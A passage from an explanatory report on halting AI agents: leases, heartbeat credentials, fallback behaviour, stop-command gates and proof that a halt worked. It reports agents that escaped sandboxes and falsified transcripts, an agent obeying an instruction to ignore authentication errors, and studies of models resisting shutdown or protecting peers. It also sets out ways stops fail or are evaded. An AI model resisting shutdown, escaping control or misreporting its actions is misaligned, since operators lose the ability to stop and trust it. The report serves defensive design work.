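| Agent checks at intervals | Speed × (delivery time + interval) | 2,400 | 35 |
| Permission expires | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 | 30 |
| Permission allows a fixed number of uses | Number of uses | 50 | 32 |

The fast agent's results match the formulas exactly, as expected, because the simulation uses the same rules. They still show why a permission lifetime that suits a person may be far too long for a fast agent. Limiting the number of uses helped greatly with the fast agent but hardly at all with the slower ones.

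In Parakhin's simulation, however, each agent counts its own uses, so the limit depends on the agent's cooperation. To enforce it on an agent that cheats, the services would have to keep a shared count, which again requires them to stay in contact. Parakhin also points out that a hostile agent could devote its remaining uses to the most harmful operations available.

Neither expiry nor revocation undoes what an agent has already done. *Nexus* (2026) tested mid-task revocation six times on a platform for running agents in the cloud and on users' devices. Revocation blocked the agent's next write every time, but the agent had already read the data it was allowed to see.

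### Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials

Deochake proposed a way in May 2026 to stop a whole tree of agents within seconds, even if the services they use cannot reach a central authority. The design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, relies on permission heartbeats that travel from parent to child:

1. **Set-up.** The parent creates a key for each child and issues a credential tied to the parent's own heartbeat key. Services store the public half of the heartbeat key.
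2. **Heartbeat.** Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message containing the number of the current time period.
3. **Request.** When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this together with the parent's latest heartbeat.
4. **Check.** The service verifies both signatures, confirms that the heartbeat comes from the right parent, and uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is no more than 30 seconds old. It doesn't need to contact anyone.
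5. **Stop.** To cut off the children, the parent stops signing. No stop command has to reach them.

Deochake calls a child that can still act after its parent's shutdown a zombie, and proves that this condition can last at most

$$W_z \le W_{\max} + \Delta_h + \varepsilon$$

where $W_{\max}$ is the oldest heartbeat a service accepts, $\Delta_h$ is the interval between heartbeats and $\varepsilon$ is the clock error. With the recommended settings this is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, plus any clock error. If a service's clock runs 30 seconds behind, the window grows to 70 seconds.

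An ordinary access token that lasts an hour can keep working 90 times as long as the 40 seconds allowed by the heartbeats in Deochake's design. The difference is smaller against a five-minute certificate, which already cuts the window to 300 seconds. A 40-second token would match the heartbeats, but a central server would have to keep issuing new tokens to every agent, while in Deochake's design one signature from the parent serves all its children.

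Deochake tested the design with agents running GPT-4o-mini in a sandbox, with settings that gave a 20-second limit. In one test, five workers kept calling tools after the experimenter killed their parent. With ordinary tokens, they made another 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens would have stayed valid for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In another test, an agent received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. It obeyed and kept trying, but the checks blocked all ten attempts.

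The largest test with real models had 49 agents on four levels: one at the root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. Killing the root cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. The agents ran under controlled conditions, and Deochake has not tested the design across real data centres in several regions.

Anyone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep signing heartbeats until services receive an instruction to reject the key, which requires a working network. Deochake would keep the key in secure hardware to prevent theft, but an attacker who controls the parent's software might be able to make the hardware sign without stealing the key. The root heartbeat should therefore come from a machine that none of the agents can use.

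The design also has no effect on services that do not check heartbeats. The July agents got into Hugging Face with credentials that Hugging Face had issued, which would have kept working even if OpenAI had stopped every heartbeat.

The design also does not detect misbehaviour. The danger lasts until someone decides to stop the parent and the window then runs out. After OpenAI's alert of 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed before responders began halting runs, so a 40-second window would have made little difference during that time.

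### A sub-agent's permission ends with its parent's

An agent whose permission is about to expire could start a sub-agent with a fresh hour, and that sub-agent could do the same 59 minutes later. The line might never end. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, prevents this with a simple rule:

$$\tau_{\text{child}} \le \tau_{\text{parent}}$$

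Here $\tau$ is the time a permission has left. If a parent's permission ends at 10:00 and it starts a sub-agent at 9:50, the sub-agent gets at most ten minutes. Tallam also forbids permissions without an end date. Agents that need more time can get repeated renewals, and each renewal leaves a record.

Draft internet standards also limit how long agents' permissions last. One by Niyikiza lets an agent create a narrower token for a sub-agent, subject to limits on the parent token's lifetime and the depth of the delegation chain. *A2A-Auth* (2026) requires agents to use short-lived credentials with an explicit expiry time.

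Spending limits need similar treatment. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and is replaced by two successors. If both inherit its limit, together they can spend 200, although neither exceeds its own limit. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, the successors have to share whatever the original had left.

The rule on lifetimes doesn't help if the operator wants to stop the parent early. If the operator revokes the parent's permission at 9:20, a sub-agent's token could still work until 10:00 unless services are notified that it is no longer valid. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one permission should invalidate every credential derived from it. But according to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), no existing standard can invalidate a whole chain in under a second. Until one can, short lifetimes at the top of the chain are the best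 protection.

### The problem with automatic renewal

A script that renews an agent's lease every ten seconds, whatever the agent is doing, defeats the lease just as a flagstick wedged against the pedal defeats a dead-man switch. Gray and Cheriton noted a mild form of this problem in 1989. A workstation that renews its leases in advance keeps renewing them even when nobody is using the files.

Automatic renewal is still worth having if it runs on a machine the operator controls. The operator can stop the agent by switching off renewal, and the agent loses its permission if the machine fails. But automatic renewal doesn't show that anyone is paying attention, and a forgotten agent could keep its permission for years.

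Giving each agent two leases would work better than asking a person to approve every renewal. Someone in charge of 50 agents with ten-minute leases would face 300 requests an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and would soon approve them without looking. With two leases, a short one that renews automatically lets the operator stop the agent within seconds. A longer one, perhaps for a working day, requires a person to confirm that the agent is still needed, ideally after seeing what it has done and how many sub-agents it has. Services would accept the agent's requests only while both leases were valid.

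The longer lease would catch forgotten agents, but it depends on the judgement of the person who decides whether to renew it. The OpenAI staff who let an evaluation continue after the earlier security alert of 27 June would probably have renewed its lease.

The operator's machine could also run automated checks before each renewal, and refuse to renew if the agent had exceeded its budget or started more sub-agents than planned. As with a vigilance control, harm can happen between checks, and agents can do a lot in that time. Deochake's five workers, for example, made 48 calls in under 12 seconds.

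### When the renewer fails

A system that halts agents whenever renewal stops will also halt them when the renewal system breaks. Under Deochake's recommended settings, a healthy group of agents freezes after 40 seconds without heartbeats, which Deochake acknowledges would be unacceptable for critical work. Recovery can also be slow. In Amazon's October 2025 outage, restoring the expired leases took three hours.

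Occasional lost heartbeats are easy to tolerate. In a simulation of 100 agents where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests, because an agent had to miss four heartbeats in a row before it was refused. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced this to 0.01%. But the routes have to reach every agent. When agents passed heartbeats to three randomly chosen peers, about 11% of agents were in groups that no heartbeat reached. With five peers, every agent received them.

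These figures assume that the parent is still sending heartbeats. Agents can keep running while the parent is down if it has signed heartbeats in advance or if services accept older ones. Both methods also let agents keep their permission for longer after the operator decides to stop them. Accepting heartbeats that are 30 seconds older raises the limit from 40 to 70 seconds, and an hour's supply of signed heartbeats could let agents continue for an hour.

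The acceptable delay depends on the agent's work. An agent that can delete a production database should lose its permission quickly, even if this causes some needless halts. One that only reads public web pages can have a long grace period. Permissions can also expire separately, so an agent could lose the right to make payments after a minute but still be able to save its work for another hour.

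### Licences for AI chips

An agent that runs its own copy of a model on its own machine doesn't need a lease to keep running. It would still lose access to its operator's accounts when its credentials expired, which may prevent most of the damage it could do. But it could steal or buy new credentials and continue.

A lease on the hardware could stop such an agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, under which AI chips would run only with a valid operating licence. If licences expired after a fixed period, a chip would stop unless its licence was renewed, whatever software was on it.

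In September 2026, Axios still presented this as a proposal. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips included the mechanism. Chips already in use without it would presumably keep running.

Letting a chip's licence expire is also an imprecise way to stop one agent, because it would stop every other program that may be sharing the chip. If the agent is on a hijacked machine, the owner will probably keep renewing the licence because everything appears normal. Someone would first have to find out which machine the agent was using, unless the authorities were willing to halt many chips at once.

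## What an agent should do when it loses contact

An expired lease stops an agent from using a service, but it can leave a database half converted or a payment unconfirmed. An operator can reduce this damage with a fallback, which is behaviour set in advance for when the agent loses contact.

### Five possible fallbacks

| Choice | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Work that is safe to interrupt anywhere, such as reading web pages | A step is left half done |
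| Finish the current step, then stop | Short steps that are hard to leave halfway | The step may be the harmful one |
| Return to a known state | Work with a reliable way to undo it | The undo may fail or erase evidence |
| Continue for a limited time | Low-risk work on an unreliable connection | Any harm continues until the deadline |
| Hand over to a person or another system | Work that cannot wait | Nobody may be ready to take it |

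An operator can combine these responses. A coding agent might keep working for two minutes in case the connection returns, finish the file it is editing, and then stop.

The fallback should be in the loop program, not in the model's instructions. If the failed connection also carried the calls to the model, the loop program cannot use the model to decide what to do next.

The program can retry its approved connection, but it should not let the agent look for another route, because an agent that searches for a way around a network block is starting to escape. The program should also treat a rejected credential as an order to stop. Otherwise the agent may wait, as one of the July agents did, and resume if the credential starts working again.

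### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

A driverless car that stops as soon as it loses contact can block a road. On 28 June 2022, nearly 60 cars run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped across San Francisco over 90 minutes after they lost contact with a company server. WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) describes a jam of as many as 20 cars downtown, some in crosswalks.

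On 18 May, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Staff could not see where the cars were or talk to passengers, and the system for steering stopped cars to the side of the road failed along with the connection. Cruise told WIRED that its fallback systems had pulled the cars over that evening, but internal documents described them as sitting in the street.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request remote confirmation before they proceed. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that, according to Waymo, its cars handled 7,000 unlit signals. But Smart Cities Dive reports that the requests overwhelmed the company's ability to respond. The cars were still connected, but a car whose request goes unanswered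 is in much the same position as one that has lost contact. An agent that asks for human approval whenever it is unsure could get stuck in the same way if many agents ask at once.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. That leaves about 64 stops, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals.

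Those few cases caused serious trouble. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., but complaints peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. because cars that take no new passengers can still be in the way.

The largest reported stoppage of 2026 was in Wuhan, China, where Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping in the middle of roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the local fleet at more than 1,000 as of late 2024, and a traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.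 Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger who was stuck on an elevated road and could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic.

The cause is still uncertain. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, attributes the stoppage to a lost cloud connection, which triggered a rule to stop in place. Zhu Xichan of Tongji University also told Wang that a communications failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. But Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The service had returned to parts of Wuhan about a month earlier, after a four-month suspension.

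Waiting also uses up resources. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked roads for hours. An agent waiting for instructions can similarly run out of money, or its credentials can expire before it saves its work.

The final draft of a Chinese national standard required a car's own system to take reasonable action when communications are unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网科技. The government issued the standard in July 2026, and it becomes mandatory in July 2027. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, also lists a Shanghai rule that requires companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless test car within 15 minutes.

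Both requirements would suit agents. A halted agent can block other programs if it still holds a lock, which prevents them from changing the same data. For an agent, pulling over means releasing its locks and closing its connections, and the loop program should be able to do this without help. The operator should also set a deadline for a person to look at any agent that has stopped.

### Aircraft that did not follow their routines

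An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so uncrewed aircraft usually have a lost-link routine. The aircraft flies a stored route to a holding area, circles there in case the link returns, and eventually goes home or lands. In US airspace, its transponder can also send code 7400 to warn controllers that the link is down.

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. Its lost-link routine should have returned it to base, but it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault. Operators regained control by switching to another ground station, and the helicopter landed safely. This worked because the second station did not depend on the routine that had failed.

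The JLENS balloon, a US Army surveillance craft, had a simpler fallback, a device that was supposed to deflate it automatically if it broke away from its tether. On 28 October 2015 it broke loose in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, where its trailing cable damaged power lines and blacked out thousands of homes. The Los Angeles Times reported that the device had not worked because nobody had installed its batteries. The tether also supplied the balloon's electricity, so the break that should have triggered the device also cut off the balloon's normal power.

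Software can have the same weakness. A program that has to fetch its fallback instructions from a server cannot read them when the network fails. Operators should therefore test the fallback by cutting the connection, not only by running the code while the network is working.

### Spacecraft timers and their limits

Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it runs out, the craft switches to backup equipment or resets its systems, because its own receiver or settings may be at fault. When an agent loses contact, the fault may be on its side too, so before treating the operator as unreachable, the loop program could restart its connection or try a second approved address.

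NASA lost contact with STEREO-B, one of a pair of craft that observe the Sun, while testing such a timer. The craft was about to pass behind the Sun and be out of contact for far longer than the timer's 72-hour limit. On 1 October 2014, after three days without a command, it reset as planned, then sent a weak signal and went silent. Engineers suspected that a faulty motion sensor had made its control system respond to a spin that was not happening. NASA briefly regained contact in 2016 but ended the recovery effort in 2018.

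The test triggered the loss, but without it the reset might only have happened later, when the craft was behind the Sun. The risk is much easier to manage for software, because an operator can test the fallback on a spare copy that has no access to real accounts.

Voyager 2 reorients itself to point its antenna at Earth several times a year on a fixed schedule, even if it has not detected a loss of contact. On 21 July 2023, a mistaken command pointed the antenna two degrees away from Earth. The next reorientation was due on 15 October, so NASA could expect to hear from the craft then even if nothing else worked. Controllers restored contact earlier, on 4 August, by sending a powerful signal from an antenna in Australia. An agent's loop program could similarly reload its approved settings and check for instructions every morning, whether or not it has registered a fault.

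Galaxy 15, a communications satellite operated by Intelsat, stopped responding to commands in April 2010 but kept transmitting. As it drifted past other satellites, its signals threatened to interfere with theirs. In December it lost its orientation, its battery drained, and its command system reset, after which it accepted commands again. An agent with a prepaid budget would also stop when the money ran out, but the operator might have to wait months, and the agent could stop in the middle of a task.

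International radio rules require satellites to be able to stop transmitting immediately on command. This did not help with Galaxy 15, which had stopped taking commands. The US rule also allows other means, including timers and limited battery life. An onboard timer can work when the command link has failed, although it may fail too if it runs on the same faulty equipment.

### When halting is worth the cost

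Let $p$ be the chance that silence means misbehaviour, $H$ the harm the agent would do by continuing, and $C$ the cost of halting an agent that was behaving well. Halting is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)C$$

Suppose $p$ is 2%, $H$ is $50,000 and $C$ is $500. The expected harm from continuing is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, and the expected cost of a needless halt is 0.98 × $500 = $490, so the agent should halt. With these values of $H$ and $C$, halting is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above about 1%. If a needless halt cost $2,000 instead, its expected cost would be $1,960, and the agent should continue.

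The hardest number to estimate is $p$. Most silences probably have innocent causes, especially where lost heartbeats cause frequent false alarms. An operator who found misbehaviour behind two of the last 100 silences would estimate 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Compared with continuing, halting costs about $400 more if the rate is 0.2% but saves about $3,000 if it is 7%. Without better evidence, halting is the safer choice.

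The rule also assumes that the halt will work, but a misbehaving agent may ignore its fallback. If $q$ is the chance that a misbehaving agent would stop, the left side becomes $pqH$. With $q$ at 30%, the expected benefit in the example falls from $1,000 to $300, less than the $490 cost. A fallback that the agent can ignore would then mostly stop agents that were doing nothing wrong. An expiring credential that services check would stop more of the misbehaving ones.

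$H$ should count only the harm the agent can do before something else stops it. If the agent's credentials expire in a minute, $H$ may be small enough to let it continue until then.

### A database migration and a batch of payments

Suppose an agent loses contact while moving a shop's customer records into a new table, 10,000 records at a time. If each batch is a transaction, the database either saves the whole batch or discards it, so stopping partway through wastes a few seconds of work and does little damage. If a needless halt costs $500, the agent should stop.

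The answer changes when the agent reaches the switch-over, the step in which the shop's website starts using the new table. If the agent stops halfway, the website may look for records in a table that is not ready. Suppose this would cost $30,000 in lost sales. The expected cost of a needless halt is then $29,400, far more than the $1,000 of expected harm from continuing, so the agent should finish the switch-over. After that, the cost of halting falls again, and the agent should stop before starting anything else.

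Returning to the old table is also an option, but only until customers start placing orders through the new one. After that, restoring the old table could lose those orders.

The operator should decide in advance which steps the agent must finish, and give each a time limit. Otherwise an agent could keep going by describing everything it did as part of the current step.

Payments are easier to interrupt because each one is separate. Suppose an agent has 200 invoices of $250 left to pay, and each late payment incurs a $2.50 fee. As in the first example, the total at risk is $50,000 and the late fees would total $500. For each payment, the expected harm from making it is $5 and the expected cost of delaying it needlessly is $2.45, so the agent should stop before the next payment however many remain.

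The difficult case is when the agent has sent a payment request but received no reply. The bank may have made the payment, or it may never have received the request. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, and marking the payment as made could leave the supplier unpaid. The agent should therefore record the payment as uncertain and stop.

### What a safe restart needs

A replacement can continue the work safely only if the stopped agent left a good record.

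| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Completed steps and the step in progress | The replacement repeats or skips work |
| A unique reference for each outside request | It pays an invoice twice |
| Version of the data and instructions | It follows a plan that is out of date |
| Current lease number | The old agent wakes up and both act |
| Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and locks | Some keep running or block other programs |
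| Remaining budget | Each restart gets a fresh allowance |

The loop program should record each action before taking it, then add the result. If the record contains an action with no result, a replacement agent can check with the outside service whether the action went through. Many payment services accept a unique reference with each request and recognise repeats, so the replacement can resend the request with the same reference without paying twice. This works only if the first agent saved the reference before it lost contact and the service still has it on record.

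The record should be on another machine, where the agent can add entries but cannot change old ones. The replacement should still compare the record with the database or bank account before acting, because some of the July agents made false entries in their transcripts. If the two don't match, a person should investigate before the work resumes.

A complete record can also preserve the cause of the problem. If the first agent read a malicious instruction before it lost contact, its notes may still contain that instruction, and a replacement that loads them may keep following it. An operator who suspects misbehaviour should give the replacement the verified list of completed steps and payments, but not the first agent's notes or conversation history.

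## Stop commands and proof that they worked

A fallback covers the time when an agent has lost contact. While the connection still works, the operator can send a stop command, which has no effect unless it reaches its target. It is harder to make sure that everything the agent has already started also stops.

### From the button to the last action

Suppose an agent is closing a customer's account. It has to refund $300, email the customer, schedule a final invoice for the evening and have a sub-agent delete old files. Halfway through, the operator notices that it is the wrong customer and presses stop. A second later the screen shows "cancelled", but some of these actions could still go ahead.

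| Work in progress | Why it can still go ahead |
|---|---|
| Refund request that is already running | The loop program may read the command only between steps |
| Email in a parallel branch | The command may halt one branch but not the other |
| Invoice waiting in a queue | A separate program will send it, and nobody has told that program to stop |
| Sub-agent deleting files | The parent may halt without passing the command on |
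| Refund that the bank has accepted | The bank completes it under its own rules |

MCP and A2A, two protocols that agents use to hand work to other programs, treat cancellation as a request. Zhu and Wang think this is right, because nobody can promise to stop remote work that has become irreversible. A "cancelled" status may therefore show only that some program has accepted the request.

### How six agent frameworks handled a stop

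Many developers build agents on a framework, which is a ready-made loop program. In July 2026, Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six of them: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan checked for four properties that an operator would expect:

1. While a person is deciding whether to approve an action, no action that needs approval takes effect.
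2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. Each action takes effect at most once, even if the program pauses and resumes.
4. Once the operator sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, such as when the tool hands over an email for delivery. The main tests used no AI model because they tested how the framework handles a given set of actions. None of the six frameworks had all four properties.

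| What went wrong | Where it happened | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| An action ran while approval was pending | LangGraph (both versions), LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI | CrewAI has no approval step before an action, only a review afterwards |
| An action ran twice after a pause | LangGraph (both versions) | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| An action took effect after a cancellation | All six | Some types of tool in LangGraph, Microsoft and OpenAI |
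| An action took effect after a reported timeout | LangGraph (both versions), Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI |

The first failure is the most serious. If an agent requests two actions in the same step, the framework may pause one for approval while the other carries on. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to test what a pause covers. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps or the 363 actions that depended on the approval did. The pause stopped later steps but not the current one. A faster human decision would not help, because the current step finishes before the framework can receive the decision.

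Khan uses the term "orphans" for actions that take effect after a cancellation. They are common when a tool runs on a separate thread, which the framework cannot interrupt. In Python, tools written to give up control while they wait stopped cleanly in three frameworks, but the same kind of tool kept going in JavaScript. To predict whether the stop button works, an operator would have to know how the developer wrote each tool. The OpenAI framework sensibly rejects timeouts on tools that it cannot cancel.

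### How often live models trigger the problem

Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran each 300 times on three tasks. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect while its approval was pending. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model had none. The counts differed because the models grouped their requests differently. The risky action went through whenever a model requested it together with another action, and DeepSeek's model always requested actions one at a time.

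Khan chose the three tasks because they tend to cause the problem, so these rates don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. In a standard benchmark of customer service tasks, the models usually looked things up in parallel but made changes one by one. Tasks with two separate changes are riskier. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each combined two actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. The models are fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently. The flaw in the frameworks will remain with any model until the frameworks' developers fix it.

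Public bug reports offer some confirmation. Khan found 13 that described failures of these kinds, including one about a LlamaIndex task that ran to the end after a user cancelled it. None described an action that went through while its approval was pending, although an operator might never notice such a case.

### A gate that every action has to pass

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. A tool must send it a request immediately before acting and can act only with its permission. Each request specifies the run, the action and whether a person must approve the action. SoundGate refuses the request if the operator has cancelled the run, if it has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected the action. Otherwise, it holds actions that need approval and releases the rest. A sub-agent or thread that keeps running after its run is cancelled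 can still send requests, but SoundGate refuses them.

When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action took effect early, and checking each change took about a millisecond. Formal checks of SoundGate's design found two bugs, one of which mixed up actions from different runs, so a gate needs as much testing as the framework it corrects.

The repair works only if every action goes through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool acts without permission, and the mistake may go unnoticed. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions.

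In July 2026, the package service was the only way out of OpenAI's sandboxes, and the agents inside escaped through flaws in it. A gate like this is safer if it does very little, because it has fewer flaws to exploit.

### What counts as a confirmed halt

A gate can stop new actions, but an operator also needs evidence about work that other services have already accepted. The operator can confirm a halt only once that evidence is complete.

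Zhu and Wang's September 2026 paper on revoking agents' authority gives an example of a halt that only looks complete. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside company. The operator cancels the task, gets a success response, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and complete the reservation.

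Their procedure for avoiding this has four steps:

1. Cut the authority. A central record retires the agent's permission, so that nobody can issue or extend anything under it. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already in transit.
2. Fence each service. Every service on the list begins to refuse the old permission. Some actions may get through between the cut and the fence, and the service has to provide a receipt for each one.
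3. Account for the messages. Each message on the list has to end up as accepted, refused or expired.
4. Combine the reports and reach a verdict.

The third step is easy to overlook. One service can report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another can report an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Both reports are true when made, but the message can still take effect.

The verdict is "quiescent" if the evidence is complete and the agent has no way left to act. It is "not quiescent" if the check finds something still live, such as an open job. It is "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, for example because a bank has not replied, or contradictory.

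All 17 cases in Zhu and Wang's small test suite came out as expected, and a separate checking program rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records. The tests ran on a local system with labels in place of real outside services, so they show that the logic works but not that banks or cloud companies would supply the evidence.

The method also covers only registered services. The July agents stored files on a public platform through an account that OpenAI learned about during its investigation. A check limited to the services OpenAI had approved could have returned "quiescent" while that account was still in use. A confirmed halt is most useful for an agent whose connections the operator has controlled from the start.

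### When a service confirms a stop but does not enforce it

A genuine confirmation that a revocation was received can give the false impression that it took effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gateways that checked agents' permissions before letting them change files or a database. Two receivers forwarded revocations to four gateways each. The researchers blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways never received it and allowed 112 of 225 calls to take effect.

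The share of about half follows from the design, because the cut-off gateways handled 112 of the calls. The test is useful because it showed that the sender saw the same acknowledgement whether or not the revocation worked. In a second test with a live agent, the normal revocation blocked all 31 of the agent's later calls. With the link cut, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 changes went through.

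Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed it is enforcing the order and a separate check of the files and database shows no new changes. An operator can also test the stop by sending a harmless request through each gateway with the old credential; if any request succeeds, the stop has failed.

### Stopping one agent or all of them

| Scope | How to stop it | Who else it disrupts | What it can miss |
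|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | End its process and revoke its credential | Few people, if the credential is its own | Its sub-agents and scheduled jobs |
| One operator's agents | Suspend the operator's accounts | Everyone who relies on that operator | Agents under other accounts |
| A whole model | The provider stops running it | All of the model's customers | Downloaded copies, and agents that switch to another model |

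Stopping one instance and everything below it seems simple until two parents share a sub-agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw each delegation as a line from one agent to another. Withdrawing a line $e$ from a network $G$ should stop only the agents

$$T = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

where $\text{reach}$ means all the agents that still have a chain of authority from a trusted starting point. In other words, an agent should stop if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn line.

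Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both use the same translation agent. If the operator withdraws the scheduling agent's delegation, the translation agent should keep working for the billing agent. A system that stops every agent below the withdrawn delegation would stop the translation agent too. In simulated networks of 2,000 agents with many shared sub-agents, this approach needlessly stopped about 80 agents on average. A system that traces delegations only within one company can make the opposite error and leave a sub-agent running at another company.

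Withdrawing both delegations at once can cause a further error. If the system considers each withdrawal separately, it counts the translation agent as still having its other parent both times, so it leaves the agent running with no authority.

The VERA rule suits a task the operator no longer needs. If the translation agent itself is misbehaving, the operator should stop it even if others depend on it.

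Shutting down a whole model disrupts far more people than a narrower stop, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. It could also make an incident worse, because the people responding to it may depend on the same model. Hugging Face, for example, used an AI model to work through its logs in July. Operators should therefore try the narrowest stop that covers all the suspect agents, and widen it quickly if they cannot tell which agents those are.

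### Who could forge a stop command or block one

Anyone who can send a stop command can shut down a business, so the receiver should check the command's digital signature. VERA also checks that the signer has the right to withdraw the delegation being revoked. The command should name its target and include a counter so that nobody can replay an old command.

Signing a stop command doesn't prevent someone from blocking it, and Liu, Yu and Jiang leave delayed and suppressed orders unsolved. The best protection is to combine the command with a lease, which runs out even if someone blocks the command. Agents should also have no access to the systems that send commands, because an agent with administrator rights, which some of the July agents had, might be able to block or forge a stop command. Police have taken over botnets' own channels to send stop commands, which shows that someone other than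 the builder can gain control of a channel.

Requiring two signatures protects against a stolen key or a rash decision, but it takes longer. One signature should be enough to halt a single agent, since a mistaken halt usually does little harm. Two make sense for a whole-model shutdown and for restarting an agent after a suspected escape.

The operator should choose from a larger group of signers. If two particular people must sign and each is unreachable 10% of the time, the command will be held up 19% of the time. If any two of five people can sign, at least four have to be unreachable to hold it up. The chance of that is

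$$5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1^4 + 0.1^5 = 0.00046$$

or about one in 2,200. This assumes that their absences are unrelated, which may not be true on a public holiday.

A stop path also decays if nobody uses it. Signers leave the company, keys expire, and developers add tools without connecting them to the gate. The JLENS balloon's deflation device had no batteries, which a rehearsal would probably have revealed. Operators should regularly stop a real but unimportant agent, without warning the staff on duty, and measure the time from the command to the agent's last action. The rehearsal should include a queued job and a sub-agent, because a test on an idle agent would miss most of the failures that Khan found.

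### Models that resist shutdown in tests

Some models interfere with shutdown in tests. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that one model interfered in up to 97% of runs, even when instructed not to. Other models rarely or never did. In early 2026 Palisade reported that a model controlling a robot dog had resisted shutdown in three of ten physical trials. Potter and colleagues found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) that several models also acted to protect other models from shutdown.

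Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. The models may have learned to value staying active, or they may resist because training rewards them for finishing tasks, which a shutdown prevents. The instructions may also have confused them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that the resistance disappeared in their tests once the instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of the task. This is good evidence that ambiguous instructions explain much of the early results. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for why models protect other models, although the instructions in those tests may have been ambiguous too.

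None of these results shows how often agents would resist in ordinary use. The cause of resistance hardly matters when designing a stop, because an agent that resists to finish its work can do as much damage as one that resists to preserve itself. In both cases, the operator needs a stop that works without the agent's cooperation.

### Who may order a stop

An operator can stop its own agents, but in most places it is unclear whether a government could order it to do so. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would settle this for the largest AI companies. It would require them to be able to stop a system from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them.

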